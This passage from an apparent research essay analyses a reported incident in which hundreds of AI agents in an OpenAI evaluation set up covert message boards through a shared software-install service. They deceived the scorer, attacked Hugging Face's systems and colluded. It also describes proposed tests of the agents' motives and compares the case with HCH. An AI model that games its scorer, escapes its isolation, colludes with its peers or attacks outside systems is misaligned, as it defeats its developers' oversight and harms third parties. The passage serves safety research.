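The output reading depends on which outputs we count. OpenAI's scorer checked only the text that each agent submitted, so it could not distinguish an agent that cheated from a skilled one. If we also count what the agents did to other people's computers, the reading implies that the group was not trying to help. But it would imply the same if a criminal had directed the agents, or if they had believed that Hugging Face was part of the test.

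On the structural reading, the group was not trying to help, because many of its members were explicitly choosing plans to deceive the scorer. No single member was responsible for this. OpenAI had erased an earlier message board when it rebuilt part of its software on 6 July, and two days later separate agents started two new ones, about five hours apart. The aim seems to have come from what the agents shared, mainly their training and their impossible tasks. The hospitals could remove one node from the malicious dosage tree, but if OpenAI had removed the agent that started either board, another agent could soon have started one.

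The group roughly fits List and Pettit's definition of an agent, since it collected information, pursued a goal and acted. A deflationist can say instead that several hundred agents were each trying to get past the same scorer and shared their work. That description is enough to explain the evidence, and OpenAI had the same reason to stop the agents under either one.

For the design-purpose reading, the agents' training matters as well as the purpose of the test. OpenAI meant the test to measure how well the agents could attack software by the specified route, and they plainly failed that purpose. But OpenAI's technical report says that training had rewarded some cheating. One agent that was supposed to recreate a program found a way to copy the original and received a high reward. Attempts to probe off-limits systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the research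 model. If the agents cheated because cheating had earned reward, they failed their builders' purpose while doing what training had selected them to do, which is the pattern suggested earlier as the mark of a malign failure.

The agents' cooperation is harder to classify. OpenAI trains models to work in teams when it gives them a tool for doing so, and it believes the unauthorised messages began as an extension of that training. If so, the agents were helping each other as OpenAI had wanted, but in a setting where it did not want them to, much as a frog snaps at a lead pellet.

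The counterfactual reading depends on what would have made the agents behave differently, and OpenAI's figures are partial evidence about that. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. This suggests that most agents would have stayed off the board if they could have passed honestly. But agents with hard tasks also ran for longer, and OpenAI found that participation rose with the amount of reasoning an agent could do, so some of the difference may be because those agents had more time to find the board.

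The agents could also accept correction from one another. One asked the group for permission to email a real researcher to request access to some data. Another vetoed this as crossing an ethical line, and the first agent complied. Nobody at OpenAI tried to correct the group during the attack, because the company did not connect the agents with Hugging Face until 20 July. The events therefore cannot show whether the agents would have stopped if the people they were supposed to be working for had told them to.

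### Hua and Singh's proposed tests

In *Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face*, Tim Hua and Aditya Singh proposed experiments that could show this. They first ask whether the model knew that OpenAI would object. They would tell the model that OpenAI's researchers will be watching its progress closely, then see whether it misbehaves less. If it does, that is evidence that it knew its actions were unwanted. Like the counterfactual definitions of intention, the experiment changes one thing the agent believes and checks whether its behavior changes.

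The result would be easier to interpret alongside a second version in which the model is told that outside systems are off limits but is told nothing about being watched. Three simple kinds of agent would then respond differently.

| Agent | Told that researchers are watching | Told that outside systems are off limits |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks the attack is allowed | attacks | stops |
| Knows it is unwanted and fears discovery | stops | attacks |
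| Knows it is unwanted and cares only about the scorer | attacks | attacks, unless the scorer would penalise it |

The transcripts suggest that many of the Hugging Face agents were closest to the last row, since they thought constantly about the scorer and hardly at all about people. If so, Hua and Singh's first experiment might find no effect even though the model knew that OpenAI would object. A real agent may also fit none of the rows. For example, it might have known about the rule but given it little weight, then stopped when somebody reminded it.

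Their other experiments test what the model would give up to succeed. In one, the model manages the beds in a simulated hospital and must keep a certain share of them occupied, so researchers can see how much harm it would do to meet the target. In another, researchers train the model on invented documents about a new law, under which hacking an outside company could lead to an investigation and the model's deletion, and then see whether it would still attack. A third makes the model believe that the grader rewards one action but a different action will get the model deployed. This separates two goals that would normally lead to the same behaviour, much as moving the coin did in CoinRun. Hua and Singh also want to know whether the model would sabotage OpenAI's safety research.

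The table of motives suggests one more test, similar to the one Ward and colleagues used with GPT-4. Before an agent joins the attack, researchers could tell it that its own answer has already passed. An agent that wanted only to pass would then have no further reason to join, while one that also wanted its peers to pass should join anyway and continue until it learned that they had.

It is unclear whether anyone has run Hua and Singh's tests on the research model. OpenAI stopped running the model on 25 July, and by the time of the outside investigation the company said that even its own researchers could not use it. OpenAI created a new test of whether models attack systems outside their task. In preliminary experiments, giving models the instructions and surrounding software that customers use, including a reminder to stay within bounds, could reduce the rate of such attacks to less than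 1% of its previous level. This is similar to the second column of the table above and suggests that the behaviour depends strongly on what the models are told. But OpenAI changed the software as well as the instructions, so the result does not show that the models stopped because they understood what people wanted.

Slocum and colleagues varied the instructions in the opposite direction by telling an agent that it had been trained to collaborate with others, which made it much more likely to ask them for help. Its peers were simulated. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), one line in a configuration file that listed a shared message board was enough to start agents coordinating there. But none of the 233 agents that held a key opened the board, so no keys were shared and the experiment reproduced only the first step of the incident. These results show how easily such a group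 can form, but the experiments did not test what its members think their developer wants.

Tests of motive can also fail when the model investigates how it will be scored. Some of the agents tested by Slocum and colleagues found the experiment's code, read how it would score them, and concluded that asking other agents for help would earn a better score. The researchers had to exclude those runs. The model that attacked Hugging Face had studied its scorer for days, so it might do the same in an experiment on its motives.

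### Compared with HCH

Nearly all the agents were copies of a single original, like the nodes of HCH, and they often helped their group as honestly as Christiano had expected copies of himself to help. Their goodwill did little for OpenAI because the group's goal was different from OpenAI's. Christiano wanted nodes to pass on concern for the user, but when the agents assigned work, they passed on the goal of getting past the scorer, usually to agents that already shared it.

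The agents communicated very differently from the nodes in HCH. A node hears only from the node that consulted it and the nodes it consults, while any agent on the board could read what any other had posted. In the earlier example of gripping warnings, each node passed them on 90% of the time, yet only 39% got through nine levels of the tree. On a shared board, each refusal removes only one participant, and everyone else can still read the proposal. The share of active agents that took part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% after one of them announced a breakthrough. Copies of a single model may all refuse or all agree, but when only some refuse, their refusals can stop others in a tree.

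An open board also lets agents see what their peers are already doing. *More than Independent* (2026) describes a quiz in which each copy of a model holds some of the answers and the instructions forbid sharing. The copies colluded more often when they had a precedent for it. The agent that continued because its peers were "doing it" may have been influenced in the same way.

The agents also ran for longer than most nodes would. In one version of Christiano's tree, each person works for only a day. The agents could run for several days, and some left notes so that other agents could continue their projects. A tree can also carry out a long project, but only by passing the work along in its questions and answers, where the developers know to look.

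The largest difference is that all the questions in a tree serve the one its user asked, whereas the agents started with hundreds of separate tasks, many of them impossible, and no question in common. They found a shared goal only because the same scorer was an obstacle to all of them. Reinforcement learning had also rewarded them for results, including some that they got by cheating, whereas Christiano's scheme trains each model to imitate a team's answers. The incident is therefore not a test of iterated amplification, and the behavior of its 700 attackers should not be used to predict what a tree would do.

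HCH rules out messages between neighbouring nodes by definition, but a tree that engineers build might not prevent them. OpenAI intended its agents to be isolated, but they turned a shared service for installing software into a message board. The nodes of a real tree will probably share computers and software too, so its developers would have to check whether any nodes had found a way to communicate.
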